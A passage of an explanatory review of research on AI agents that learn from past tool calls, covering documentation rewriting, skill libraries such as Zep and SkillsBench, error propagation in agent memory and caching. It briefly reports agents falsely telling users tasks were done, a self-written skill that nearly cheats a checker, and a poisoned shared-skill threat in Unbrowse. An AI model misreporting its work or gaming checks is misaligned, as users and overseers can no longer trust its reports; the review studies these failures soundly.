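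Play2Prompt's chess descriptions explain at length how to write a board position but hardly mention when to use each engine. One contains the phrase "Alias: endgame_specialist", so the engine's real name seems to have leaked into the text, and this may account for part of Play2Prompt's 35.8%. The cause of its 0.25% is clearer, since GPT-5 almost always chose the 1800 engine, whose description gives a search depth of eight half-moves, while the 2400 engine's description gives no figure. EasyTool wrote nearly the same text for every engine because it started from identical descriptions.

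In search, the gain with nine tools is the more convincing one. GPT-5 answered about 28 more of the 747 test questions correctly than with the original documentation, and its average number of searches fell from 10.0 to 6.3.

Hallinan and colleagues overstate ToolObserver's gain when the general search tool is added. They write that it "recovers a significant portion of the performance gap", but the score rises from 21.8% to 22.1%, a gain of 0.3 points out of a possible 6.0, or about two questions. The standard error of a score near 22% on 747 questions is about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

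GPT-5-mini's results show the opposite pattern. ToolObserver raised its score from 9.7% to 12.8% with the general tool, but only from 3.1% to 3.2% without it. EasyTool reached 7.1% without the general tool. The researchers dismiss that result as chance, but EasyTool's 3.9-point lead over ToolObserver is about as large as GPT-5's gain with nine tools, which they treat as real.

Readers can therefore form different impressions of the work. Samaya AI's *When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, a blog post from the company where several of the researchers work, emphasises an average lead of 18.6% over earlier methods. The programme of the conference where Hallinan and colleagues presented the benchmark in May 2026 instead notes that most current agents show limited ability to adapt to opaque tools. Both descriptions are fair if the lead comes mainly from functions, which is consistent with Samaya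 AI's report that the largest gains came where the agent started with little more than placeholder names.

### Why errors are more useful than weak results

GPT-5 came within nine points of its best possible score on functions without seeing any correct answers. On chess, it stayed far below its best possible score even though the editor received a score for every attempt. This difference probably arises because a malformed function call produces an error that identifies the fault, like the message about `vertices`.

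A chess engine gives no such message. When the opening specialist picks a random move in an endgame, it still returns a legal move in the correct notation, as it would with a good move. The damage may appear only several moves later, after replies by the opponent and suggestions from other engines. The agent also calls only one engine per move, so it never sees what another would have played in the same position.

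Search results fall in between, because they often contain clues about their source. In an illustration by Hallinan and colleagues, two tools answer a question about how long flu is contagious. One cites Reddit and the other the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, so the editor can document the first as drawing on online forums and the second on medical sources. Similarly, an agent can see that a search tool keeps returning news articles, but not which relevant documents the tool missed.

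Samaya AI, which builds agents for financial research, gives two similar examples from its field, neither of which produces an error. A market-data tool may seem to offer live prices but return them an hour late. Two tools may both report a company's "revenue" when one gives the published figure and the other an adjusted one.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of unreliable tools, supports this explanation. It gave some failing agents more attempts and told others what was wrong with their tools. Agents that knew which fault they faced could often recover. Whether it was better to retry or switch tools depended on the fault.

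The environments in OpaqueToolsBench differed in more than feedback. ToolObserver had up to ten rounds to learn each function but only three for chess and search, and GPT-5 used its lowest reasoning setting while exploring chess. More rounds or more reasoning might have narrowed the gap. A direct test of feedback's effect would keep the tools the same and vary only how informative their error messages are.

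### Checking a rewrite before keeping it

ToolObserver's offline mode keeps the documentation from the last round without checking whether an earlier version worked better. DocsChisel, the later system from Lu and colleagues, changes one tool's documentation at a time, runs the agent on a separate set of tasks, and keeps the new version only if the agent does at least as well as with the original. It also reruns tasks the agent could already do and records any that now fail.

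A check on each tool separately might have caught the description that recommends the opening engine for endgames. ToolObserver's average improved despite that mistake, so a single score for all four engines would not have revealed it. DocsChisel also starts every rewrite from the tool's original text to keep errors from accumulating, which does not work when there is no original text. In a related approach, *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* draws general rules from successful and failed trajectories and uses them to revise descriptions.

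How well all these methods work depends on which model rewrites the documentation. Hallinan and colleagues tested this on tasks where the agent had to choose among several functions with hidden names. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the editor, the score fell from 64% to 62% with GPT-5 as the agent, and from 62% to 54% with GPT-5-mini as the agent. The effect was larger in DocsChisel, where the GPT-4o agent completed 56% of the data-analysis tasks using documentation rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 21% when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

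## Saving calls that worked as reusable skills: Zep Agent Skills and SkillsBench

ToolObserver uses an agent's attempts to improve documentation. An agent can also keep the successful attempt itself as a skill. *Voyager* (2023) did this in the video game Minecraft. One model chose a task, and another wrote a JavaScript program to carry it out. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up, a third model, the critic, judged whether the program had done the task. If it hadn't, the agent tried again with the critic's feedback. Once a program succeeded, the agent stored it in a library, where later programs could build on it. The agent could also use the library to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world.

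### Raw calls, summaries or code

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, compared ways of storing calls that worked. They collected successful runs by agents that had the API documentation, then used the calls to help agents without it. Some agents received raw examples, each containing the task, the earlier steps and the call. Others received documentation that a model wrote from these examples, with or without the calls attached. The table shows success rates in percent for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, with five examples per function.

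| Benchmark | Raw examples | Generated documentation | Generated documentation and calls | Original documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 41.5 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 24.2 |
| τ-Bench (online retail) | 48.5 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 78.6 |
| CRMArena (customer records) | 69.2 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 72.1 |

The generated documentation often left out details about arguments. In τ-Bench, for example, an order number must start with "#", but none of the generated documents mentioned this. Without the "#", the service returned only "Order not found", which does not show that the format was wrong. When the researchers added the rule to the agent's guidelines by hand, its success rate rose from 10% to 49%.

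Those guidelines came from another experiment, in which the agent practised on training tasks and a second model criticised each call. In one attempt, the agent replied to an email using an invented ID, and the critic pointed out that it should have searched for the email first. On WorkBench, the guidelines raised the score from 30.1% with generated documentation alone to as much as 42.5%. Raw examples scored 44.1% on the same tasks without any practice, so the critiques mainly restored what the summary had lost. The guidelines made almost no difference on τ-Bench.

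Raw examples have drawbacks too, including the space they take up. With 15 examples per function instead of five, GPT-4o's input became too long and its τ-Bench score fell from 54.6% to zero. Patel and colleagues warn that their test tasks resembled the training tasks, which favours an agent that can copy an old call.

A third option is to store code. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a pattern that several successful runs share and turns it into a program. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, one run may find a book after opening two drawers and another may find a mug after visiting two shelves. The shared program visits one place after another, opens whatever it can and stops when it finds the object. The system tests each program on tasks set aside for this purpose and discards any that keep failing.

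With five such programs, GPT-4o solved 99.3% of 134 new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 96.3% without skills. With the same procedures stored as text, it solved 97.0%, or three fewer tasks than with code. Merging the runs had a much larger effect. When the researchers stored a separate skill for each successful run, the library grew to 43 overlapping skills, the agent often chose the wrong variant, and the success rate fell to 53.0%. Voyager also stores one program per success, but this experiment did not test it.

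### How Zep turns verified attempts into skills

Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe Zep Agent Skills, a service that builds such a library for agents in commercial use. They work for Zep AI, which sells the service, and they ran the evaluation themselves. Zep stores each skill as a record with separate fields, such as the steps and the conditions for using them. It then generates a text file from the record in an open format that agents such as Claude Code and Codex can load.

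The harness first logs the attempt's calls and replies in order, along with the reported outcome. Zep then rates the evidence for that outcome according to who supplied it. An agent's own report of success is weak evidence, while a verdict from a registered test program or an authorised person is strong. In the hotel example, the agent's statement that it had filed the claim would be weak evidence. A check by the accounting system that there is exactly one claim, for 180 euros, would be strong evidence. Zep can confirm who sent a verdict but not whether it is true.

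Next, a language model called the Reflector reads the attempts and drafts a skill. The draft states when to use the procedure, its steps, what the agent should see after each step and when to stop. The Reflector replaces names and ID numbers with placeholders and cites the logged event behind each claim. An ordinary program checks that the cited events exist, and a second model, the Curator, judges whether they support the claims. Only a strongly verified success can support a step, but a failed attempt can support a warning. Other checks look for personal data and for instructions that an attacker may have planted in a tool's reply.

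By default, Zep then adds the skill to the library without human review and without running it. Running it would require a safe test environment and access to each customer's tools. Voyager and SKILL-DISCO, by contrast, test a program before storing it. Zep verifies the original attempt, but the skill text written from it gets only automated review unless the customer requires its own tests or a person's approval.

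When a new task arrives, the agent searches the library, reads the names and descriptions of the matching skills, and opens the ones it wants. Zep ranks the results by multiplying how well the words match by a weight

*w* = (*k* · *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

where *n* is the number of verified successes behind the skill (counting a task and its retries once), *t* is the number of later uses with a strongly verified outcome, *s* is how many of those succeeded, and *k* sets how much the starting value counts. Suppose *k* is 4. A skill based on one success starts at 0.5. Four successful uses raise its weight to 0.75, and four failures lower it to 0.25.

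### Repeating a stronger model's tasks

To test the service, Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt every task in three benchmarks. Zep compiled skills from Opus's verified successes. Three cheaper models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills.

The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. The gains were 5.2 to 15.5 points on τ³-bench, which simulates customer service at a bank, and 4.5 to 18.8 points on AppWorld, where agents write code that calls the APIs of simulated apps. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of 625 office and IT tasks governed by written policies, the gains were 8.4 to 11.4 points. All three models scored higher on that benchmark with skills at their lowest reasoning effort than without skills at their highest (37.9% against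 33.3% for GPT-6 Luna).

Agents also did worse on some tasks with skills. Chalef and colleagues count a task as a win for skills if the agent passed at least two of three trials with them and at most one without. Depending on the combination, EnterpriseOps-Gym had 73 to 94 wins and 14 to 32 losses. In three to nine of the losses, the agent had read the skill for that same task, which Opus had passed.

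One AppWorld scenario shows how a verified success can produce a bad skill. One version of the task concerned items "liked and downloaded", and another concerned items "liked or downloaded". The compiler merged the two procedures but kept only one of the rules, so the skill was wrong for the other version. Both original attempts could have been correct, since the models introduced the mistake when they combined them into one text.

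In all three benchmarks, the harness listed the skills' names and descriptions in the agent's prompt, so these experiments did not test Zep's search. The researchers also froze the library beforehand, so the weights could not change with use.

### How much of the gain is recall

The cheaper models were repeating tasks that Opus had already attempted, so a skill could help by teaching a general procedure or by recording how to do that particular task. Chalef and colleagues separated the tasks by whether there was a success to draw on. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with ranges covering the different models and reasoning efforts.

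| Benchmark | Tasks with a success to draw on | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench | +17.0 (Opus passed all four trials) | +0.6 (Opus never passed) |
| AppWorld | +5.9 to +22.2 (a skill cites the task's own successful attempt) | −1.4 to +2.1, except +9.0 for GPT-6 Luna at low effort |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | +11.0 to +18.2 (Opus passed) | +2.0 to +5.6 (Opus failed) |

Each AppWorld scenario has three versions with different values, and each of the 48 "other tasks" had a skill compiled from a different version of its scenario. If the skills mainly taught a general procedure, these tasks should have gained almost as much as the 96 whose own attempts the skills cited, but they mostly gained nothing. This result fits recall better than general instruction, although the 48 tasks may have been easier from the start, leaving less room for improvement.

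In the banking tasks, the skills also include the names of some tools that an agent would otherwise have to find in a knowledge base. These tools are missing from the agent's tool list, and their names end in numbers that it cannot guess. The experiment did not measure how much of the gain came from the names rather than the procedures.

There is some evidence that skills help with new tasks. In an earlier experiment, Chalef and colleagues compiled skills from one part of EnterpriseOps-Gym and tested them on 152 other tasks. Four combinations of model and effort gained 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the rest showed no clear gain. Results were better on ALFWorld, where a small model, Qwen3-8B, used skills compiled from its own runs. Its success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose from 74.6% to 82.8%, even though its prompt already included a solved example of the same type of task. But ALFWorld has only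 six types of task, so the skills only had to carry over to new rooms and objects, not to new types of task.

Most of the measured gain therefore comes from recalling solved tasks. Recall can still be valuable to a company that handles the same request every week. Chalef and colleagues suggest having an expensive model solve a task once and a cheap one repeat it.

Whether this saves money depends on how often the task recurs. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, recommends that any claim about cost state whether it includes preparation and how many uses that cost is spread over. Zep's figures count only the tokens used by the cheaper models, not those used in the Opus runs or in compiling the skills. Tokens per passed task fell by 7% to 45% on τ³-bench, but even without counting that preparation they rose in seven of nine combinations on AppWorld, where the tasks were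 shorter and the list of skills took up more of the input.

### SkillsBench: skills written before any attempt

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict Zep's. Their benchmark has 87 tasks with automatic checks, each paired with skills that people selected or wrote. They also had agents write their own skills. The table gives pass rates in percent, with the change from the no-skills rate in brackets.

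| Agent | No skills | Curated skills | Skills the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 (+18.2) | 34.9 (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 (+19.7) | 35.5 (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 (+24.8) | 24.5 (−11.5) |

According to the appendix, one agent wrote these skills after receiving the task's instructions and a general guide to writing skills. It could inspect the files but was told "Do not solve the task directly". A fresh agent then attempted the task using only the skills from the first session. The first agent had no successful attempt to learn from, and nobody tested what it wrote. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can write instructions in advance, while Zep's measures how much a stored success helps.

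An audit of selected runs traced one failure to a generated skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object. The skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion by a factor of 1,000. Two solving agents ran its script without questioning this and submitted a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The researchers later changed the task's check to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example less clear-cut.

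In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills. The skills' content cannot have affected those runs, so bad advice alone does not explain the lower scores. On Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. In one run, the first agent had already produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task.

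The best result for a self-written skill was close to cheating, because the skill named the exact components to fix and the identifiers that the automatic check would look for. The agent that wrote the skill had worked in the same environment as the agent that used it.

Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across all 18 combinations of model and harness, but they lowered it on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills led the agent to use an unnecessarily elaborate method or replaced a better one it would have chosen itself. The five tasks with the longest skill texts gained only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 points for tasks with short or medium ones.

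Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some curated skills nearly give away the solution. For a task about flooding at river stations, three skills supply the API to call, the address of the flood-threshold data and code for counting flooded days. Li and colleagues screened the SkillsBench skills for task-specific answers, but a skill can pass that screen and still fit its task unusually well.

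Neither study compares a skill with a plain memory of the successful attempt. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) design an experiment that varies skills and memory separately, but they have not yet published results.

### Finding the right skill in a large library

A stored skill helps only if the agent opens it. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and made the SkillsBench tasks progressively more realistic. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's pass rates.

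| What the agent had | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 |
| Curated skills, with a free choice | 51.2 |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 |
| Search of the full collection, including the curated skills | 40.1 |
| Search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4 |
| No skills | 35.4 |

Adding irrelevant skills, for a total of only five, lowered the agent's score by almost eight points. When it had to search a collection with no skills made for the task, most of the benefit disappeared. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in that condition than with no skills at all, possibly because they spent effort on unhelpful instructions.

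The search method also matters. Claude's top five results contained 26.6% of the curated skills when it could search only by keyword, and 63.1% when it could search by meaning. This is a reason to doubt Zep's choice to rely on keyword search. Chalef and colleagues argue that keyword search suits short descriptions with explicit names, but they did not compare the two methods. Zep does first narrow the search by task type and available tools.

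*Skill-Use* (2026) and *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) both report that agents with large skill libraries tend to open no skill rather than the wrong one. In the second study, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6% as the library grew. Yet when the same models were asked only to choose skills from the full library, they found 73.9% of the right ones. The models could often recognise a relevant skill but did not look for one in the middle of a task. A harness could therefore help by making the choice of skills a separate step.

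The problem starts well below 34,000 skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which models picked the right skill at least 96% of the time from a library of 16 to 32, but only 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. Putting every skill in full into the agent's input does not solve this. In *SkillSeek* (2026), this increased token use by 59% with 192 skills, and the pass rate was no higher than without skills. A conventional search program that used no language-model tokens did about as well as a search run by a model.

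### Unbrowse: sharing calls to websites' internal APIs

Zep's customers can share skills only within their own organisation or application. Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, propose a library that anyone's agents can use. Their system, Unbrowse, stores calls to the undocumented APIs behind ordinary websites. For example, a shop's page may fetch current prices from an API that the shop built only for its own site. An agent that knows the right call can get the prices without loading the page.

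When an agent needs something from a website, Unbrowse first looks for a stored call on the user's computer and then in the shared index. If it finds none, it opens the site in a browser without a visible window and records the traffic. It filters out advertising and analytics, then uses the remaining requests to work out which addresses to call, what parameters they take and what they return. It publishes this information as a skill. Passwords and other credentials stay on the user's computer.

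Tham and colleagues timed requests for information from 94 websites that were already in the index. Stored calls took 0.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.4 seconds for a scripted browser that loaded the page and extracted the same data. Learning a new site took an average of 12.4 seconds over 20 sites, and they estimate that a stored call typically makes up for this time after three to five uses. All the measurements came from one laptop in Singapore and cover only calls that read data.

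Tham works for Unbrowse AI, which has a financial interest in the idea. Agents would pay a fraction of a cent to search the index and up to two cents to install a skill. The platform would keep about a tenth of the installation fee, and most of the rest would go to the users whose agents had discovered or improved the call.

A website's owner can register and charge for each call, but Unbrowse also covers unregistered sites without consulting or paying their owners. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that calls to these sites are in a "grey area". They say that the system does not bypass logins, but it does not yet check robots.txt, the file that specifies what automated visitors may fetch from a site.

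Sharing also exposes agents to other people's mistakes and attacks. Unbrowse checks that a new skill has the right structure but does not run its calls before publishing it. An attacker could publish a call that behaves properly at first and later sends the user's data elsewhere. Tham and colleagues leave this threat to future work. Unbrowse retests stored calls every six hours, but only those that just read data, so a stored call that places an order would first be tested when another user's agent tried to buy something.

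## How stored successes spread errors: the Anti-Persistence experiments

A bad record can spread errors even within one agent's private memory, because agents tend to copy stored records that resemble the current task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) named this tendency experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. In all three agents they tested, the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output in that record.

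### Copying good and bad records

Of the three agents, EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on a network. They ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied what the agents added to memory as they worked. The table shows success rates in percent.

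| What the agent added to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third.

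With AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues tested whether wrong records caused the loss. They repeated each run with the same retrieved records, but replaced the path stored in each record with the correct one. Performance improved at once. When the agent stored everything, or only what a language model approved, the performance gap between the original and corrected records kept growing, as would be expected if the agent copied a flawed path, stored the copy and later copied that. The researchers call this process error propagation. When the agent stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

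The researchers also tried deleting records. Dropping those the agent had rarely retrieved recently shrank the memory by at least 60% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. A second rule deleted any record retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. With results graded against the correct answers, this rule raised CIC-IoT Agent's score from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model grading them instead, the score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model misjudged some useful records. The result with the language model may be the better guide for live services without an answer key.

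### How a deleted rule can come back

Deleting a bad record may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes an attempt, the agent stores the attempt, and a model later uses it to write a new rule with the same fault. This cycle can affect agents that store rules, summaries or skills as well as trajectories.

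The currency tool from the first section can illustrate the cycle with an invented case:

1. The agent converts dollars to yen with `unit` set to "minor". For yen the result is correct, so the agent stores the rule "set `unit` to minor".
2. Following this rule, it converts 200 dollars to euros and gets 18000. The harness checks only that the service accepted the call, so it stores the attempt as a success.
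3. A developer notices the bad rule and deletes it, but leaves the stored attempts alone.
4. A model summarises the recent successes, finds two conversions that used "minor" and writes the same rule again.

A stricter check before storage, like the one Zep uses, could stop the cycle at the second step.

Wang and colleagues express the risk as a product of three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the attempts being summarised include one made under a faulty rule, *α* the chance that the model then writes a faulty rule, and *η* the chance that the system then stores it. The chance that all three happen is

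*q* × *α* × *η*

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one summary in ten would add a faulty rule in this way. A system can lower the risk by leaving affected attempts out of the summary, which reduces *q*, or by rejecting faulty rules, which reduces *η*. The formula describes a single summary, so it does not show that errors multiply over time.

### Anti-Persistence: guidance for one task only

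Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Anti-Persistence, that stores trajectories and their outcomes instead of rules. It writes guidance for the current task if that seems useful, then discards it. This prevents direct reuse of a bad rule, but faulty guidance can still affect later tasks through the trajectory it shaped.

Before each task, the system chooses one of four modes:

- **None:** the agent reads up to five similar trajectories as they are, including failures.
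- **Imitation:** a model extracts reusable patterns of action from successful trajectories.
- **Strategic:** a model uses successful trajectories to write a higher-level plan, with subgoals and their order.
- **Corrective:** a model studies failed trajectories, with one success for contrast if available, and writes warnings about what to avoid.

To choose a mode, the system looks up the ten most similar tasks in a log of earlier choices and results. Each success earned a reward of 1 and each failure 0, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra model call to write guidance. The system averages the rewards for each mode, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks, and adds a bonus for modes with few entries:

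score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of log entries consulted and *n* is the number that used the mode being scored. The system chooses the mode with the highest score. To keep gathering evidence on all four, it uses the modes in turn during the first three rounds and later picks one at random for a tenth of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues give a constructed example in which the agent has to heat an egg and an extra model call lowers a mode's score by 0.20. Two of the ten log entries used the corrective mode, with an average success of 0.85, so its score is 0.85 − 0.20 + 0.54 = 1.19. Reading trajectories directly, also with two entries, scores 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64. The system therefore picks the corrective mode, which produces warnings such as not to heat an object before picking it up.

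### Ten rounds of household, shopping and science tasks

The main experiments used three text-based simulations: ALFWorld for household tasks, WebShop for online shopping and ScienceWorld for elementary science. None of them is a suite of APIs. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then took a test on separate tasks with the memory frozen.

The table shows success rates in percent after the last round, averaged over three runs. ReAct is a basic agent loop without memory across tasks, and ExpeL is an earlier method that stores rules drawn from past attempts.

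| Model and benchmark | ReAct | ExpeL | Stored trajectories | Stored rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
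| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Memory sometimes lowered scores. Llama-4-Scout solved 29.3% of the household tasks without memory but 7.2% with ExpeL. The effect depended heavily on the model, as ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on the same tasks from 70.4% to 88.0%.

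The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates these results, since agents with only stored rules scored higher than agents with no memory in all nine settings. But adding rules to stored trajectories lowered the score in seven of the nine. This fits Patel and colleagues' earlier finding that raw examples of calls often help more than documentation written from those examples.

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored trajectories, and had the best score in seven settings. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, storing both trajectories and rules did better than Anti-Persistence. With Gemma on ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes notes about its failures, had the best score at 98.0%.

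The lead also depends on the settings. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the researchers tried eight variants that changed how quickly old feedback loses weight, how many trajectories the agent retrieves or how many log entries the system consults. All eight scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for plain stored trajectories, so part of the lead on WebShop may come from a lucky choice of settings.

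Anti-Persistence made the fewest model calls on average, at about 9.3 per task, slightly below the 9.5 for stored trajectories. A low number of calls can also be a bad sign. Llama-4-Scout with both kinds of memory made about one call per ScienceWorld task and solved 7.2% of the tasks, so it probably gave up early.

### Which parts of the cycle have causal evidence

A small controlled test on 30 of AppWorld's API tasks supports the first step of the cycle, in which a faulty rule spoils an attempt. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills, one correct and one wrong, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted the same tasks with each set and with no skills. It solved 12 tasks (40%) with the correct skills, 6 (20%) with the wrong ones and 7 (23%) with none, so the wrong skills led to only one fewer success than having no skills. The test did not examine whether the spoiled attempts led to new faulty rules.

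Another controlled comparison changed only whether the system stored its guidance or discarded it. Storing it lowered the score in all four simulated settings, from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld and from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The lower scores may not have come from repeated errors, though, because old guidance may not have suited later tasks.

The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if agents did at least five points worse on test tasks where they retrieved it than on the others. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from attempts made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged. The largest difference was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since the agent may keep retrieving related rules for them and failing anyway.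 The researchers also don't have the number of rules in each group, which makes the differences hard to interpret.

Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules raised the score for stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

The timing of retrieval matters too. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the stored records unchanged and let agents decide when to consult them. In nearly all settings, this worked better than supplying records at the start or at every step. In 10 of 12 comparisons, agents given records at random moments did worse than agents that asked for records and received none.

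### When a correct call becomes outdated

A correct record can also become wrong when the service changes. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small simulated services. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field `guests`. The new tool definition shows the new name, but the agent copies its earlier call. The service accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and saves a meeting without participants.

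The table shows the success rates, in percent, of six models on a task that followed such a change. Incomplete documentation gave the permitted range of a value but not its meaning. For example, it stated that priority runs from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest priority.

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
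| Incomplete | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Complete | 88–100 | 100 | 26–49 |

Experience made the agents largely stop checking before they acted. With complete documentation, agents that had done an earlier task looked something up before their first write in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. In 347 of 348 failures with outdated experience, the agent told the user that the task was done. The success rate with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

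Xu and colleagues designed the services to accept outdated calls without returning an error. A service that rejects unknown fields would return an error for `attendees`, but it could not detect a reversed priority scale, because the old number would still be valid.

### Cached plans and cached answers

Developers also reuse past work to save time and money. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) store the plan from a successful run under a keyword for its general purpose, such as "mean calculation". A small model first removes names and figures from the plan. When a new request has the same keyword, another small model adapts the plan, which saves a call to an expensive model. Over five sets of tasks, this cut costs by 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of always using the expensive model. In a test on financial questions, it cut the running time by 27.28%.

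Looser matching lowers the cost but leads to more mistakes. On the financial questions, the cache supplied a plan for 46% of requests when keywords had to match exactly, and accuracy was 85.5%. Accepting keywords with a similarity above 60% raised the share to 64% and halved the cost, but accuracy fell to 77.0%.

A plan without names or figures can remain useful when the data change. A stored answer is more fragile, since a question about yesterday's temperature has a new answer every day. Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, built a cache for questions about industrial equipment that sorts each one by how it depends on time:

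- Questions about the live state of a machine bypass the cache.
- Questions that do not depend on time can reuse an answer to a similar question.
- Phrases such as "yesterday" become actual dates before the search.
- Questions about a fixed period can reuse an answer only if its dates are compatible.

Answering from the cache alone was typically 30.6 times faster than running the agent. But in a test of the full system on 80 questions, the cache supplied 36 answers, at least nine of them to questions with no equivalent in the cache. One user asked for the tonnage readings of two chillers in December 2020 and received the load percentage of one chiller in June 2020. The judging model scored the match 0.97, above the required 0.92. The program could not yet turn phrases like "June 2020" into exact dates, so it probably compared the questions without checking the period.

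### How a cache can detect an outdated entry

Few systems check a stored procedure just before reusing it, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, describes version tracking for stored calls as essential but rare.

The simplest check is an expiry time, but no single limit suits every tool. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia result may stay valid for weeks and a financial price for seconds.

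A cache can also store a fingerprint of whatever the entry depends on. Merchant and colleagues save the list of available tools with a code computed from the servers' registered locations and the modification times of their source files. The system fetches a new list when the code no longer matches, such as after a file changes, or when 24 hours have passed. The cache cut the time spent finding tools from 2.1 to 0.007 seconds.

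The method requires access to the server's files, which users of an outside API do not have. They could fingerprint the tool definition instead. That would reveal the change from `attendees` to `guests` but not the reversed priority scale, because the definition was the same in both versions in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

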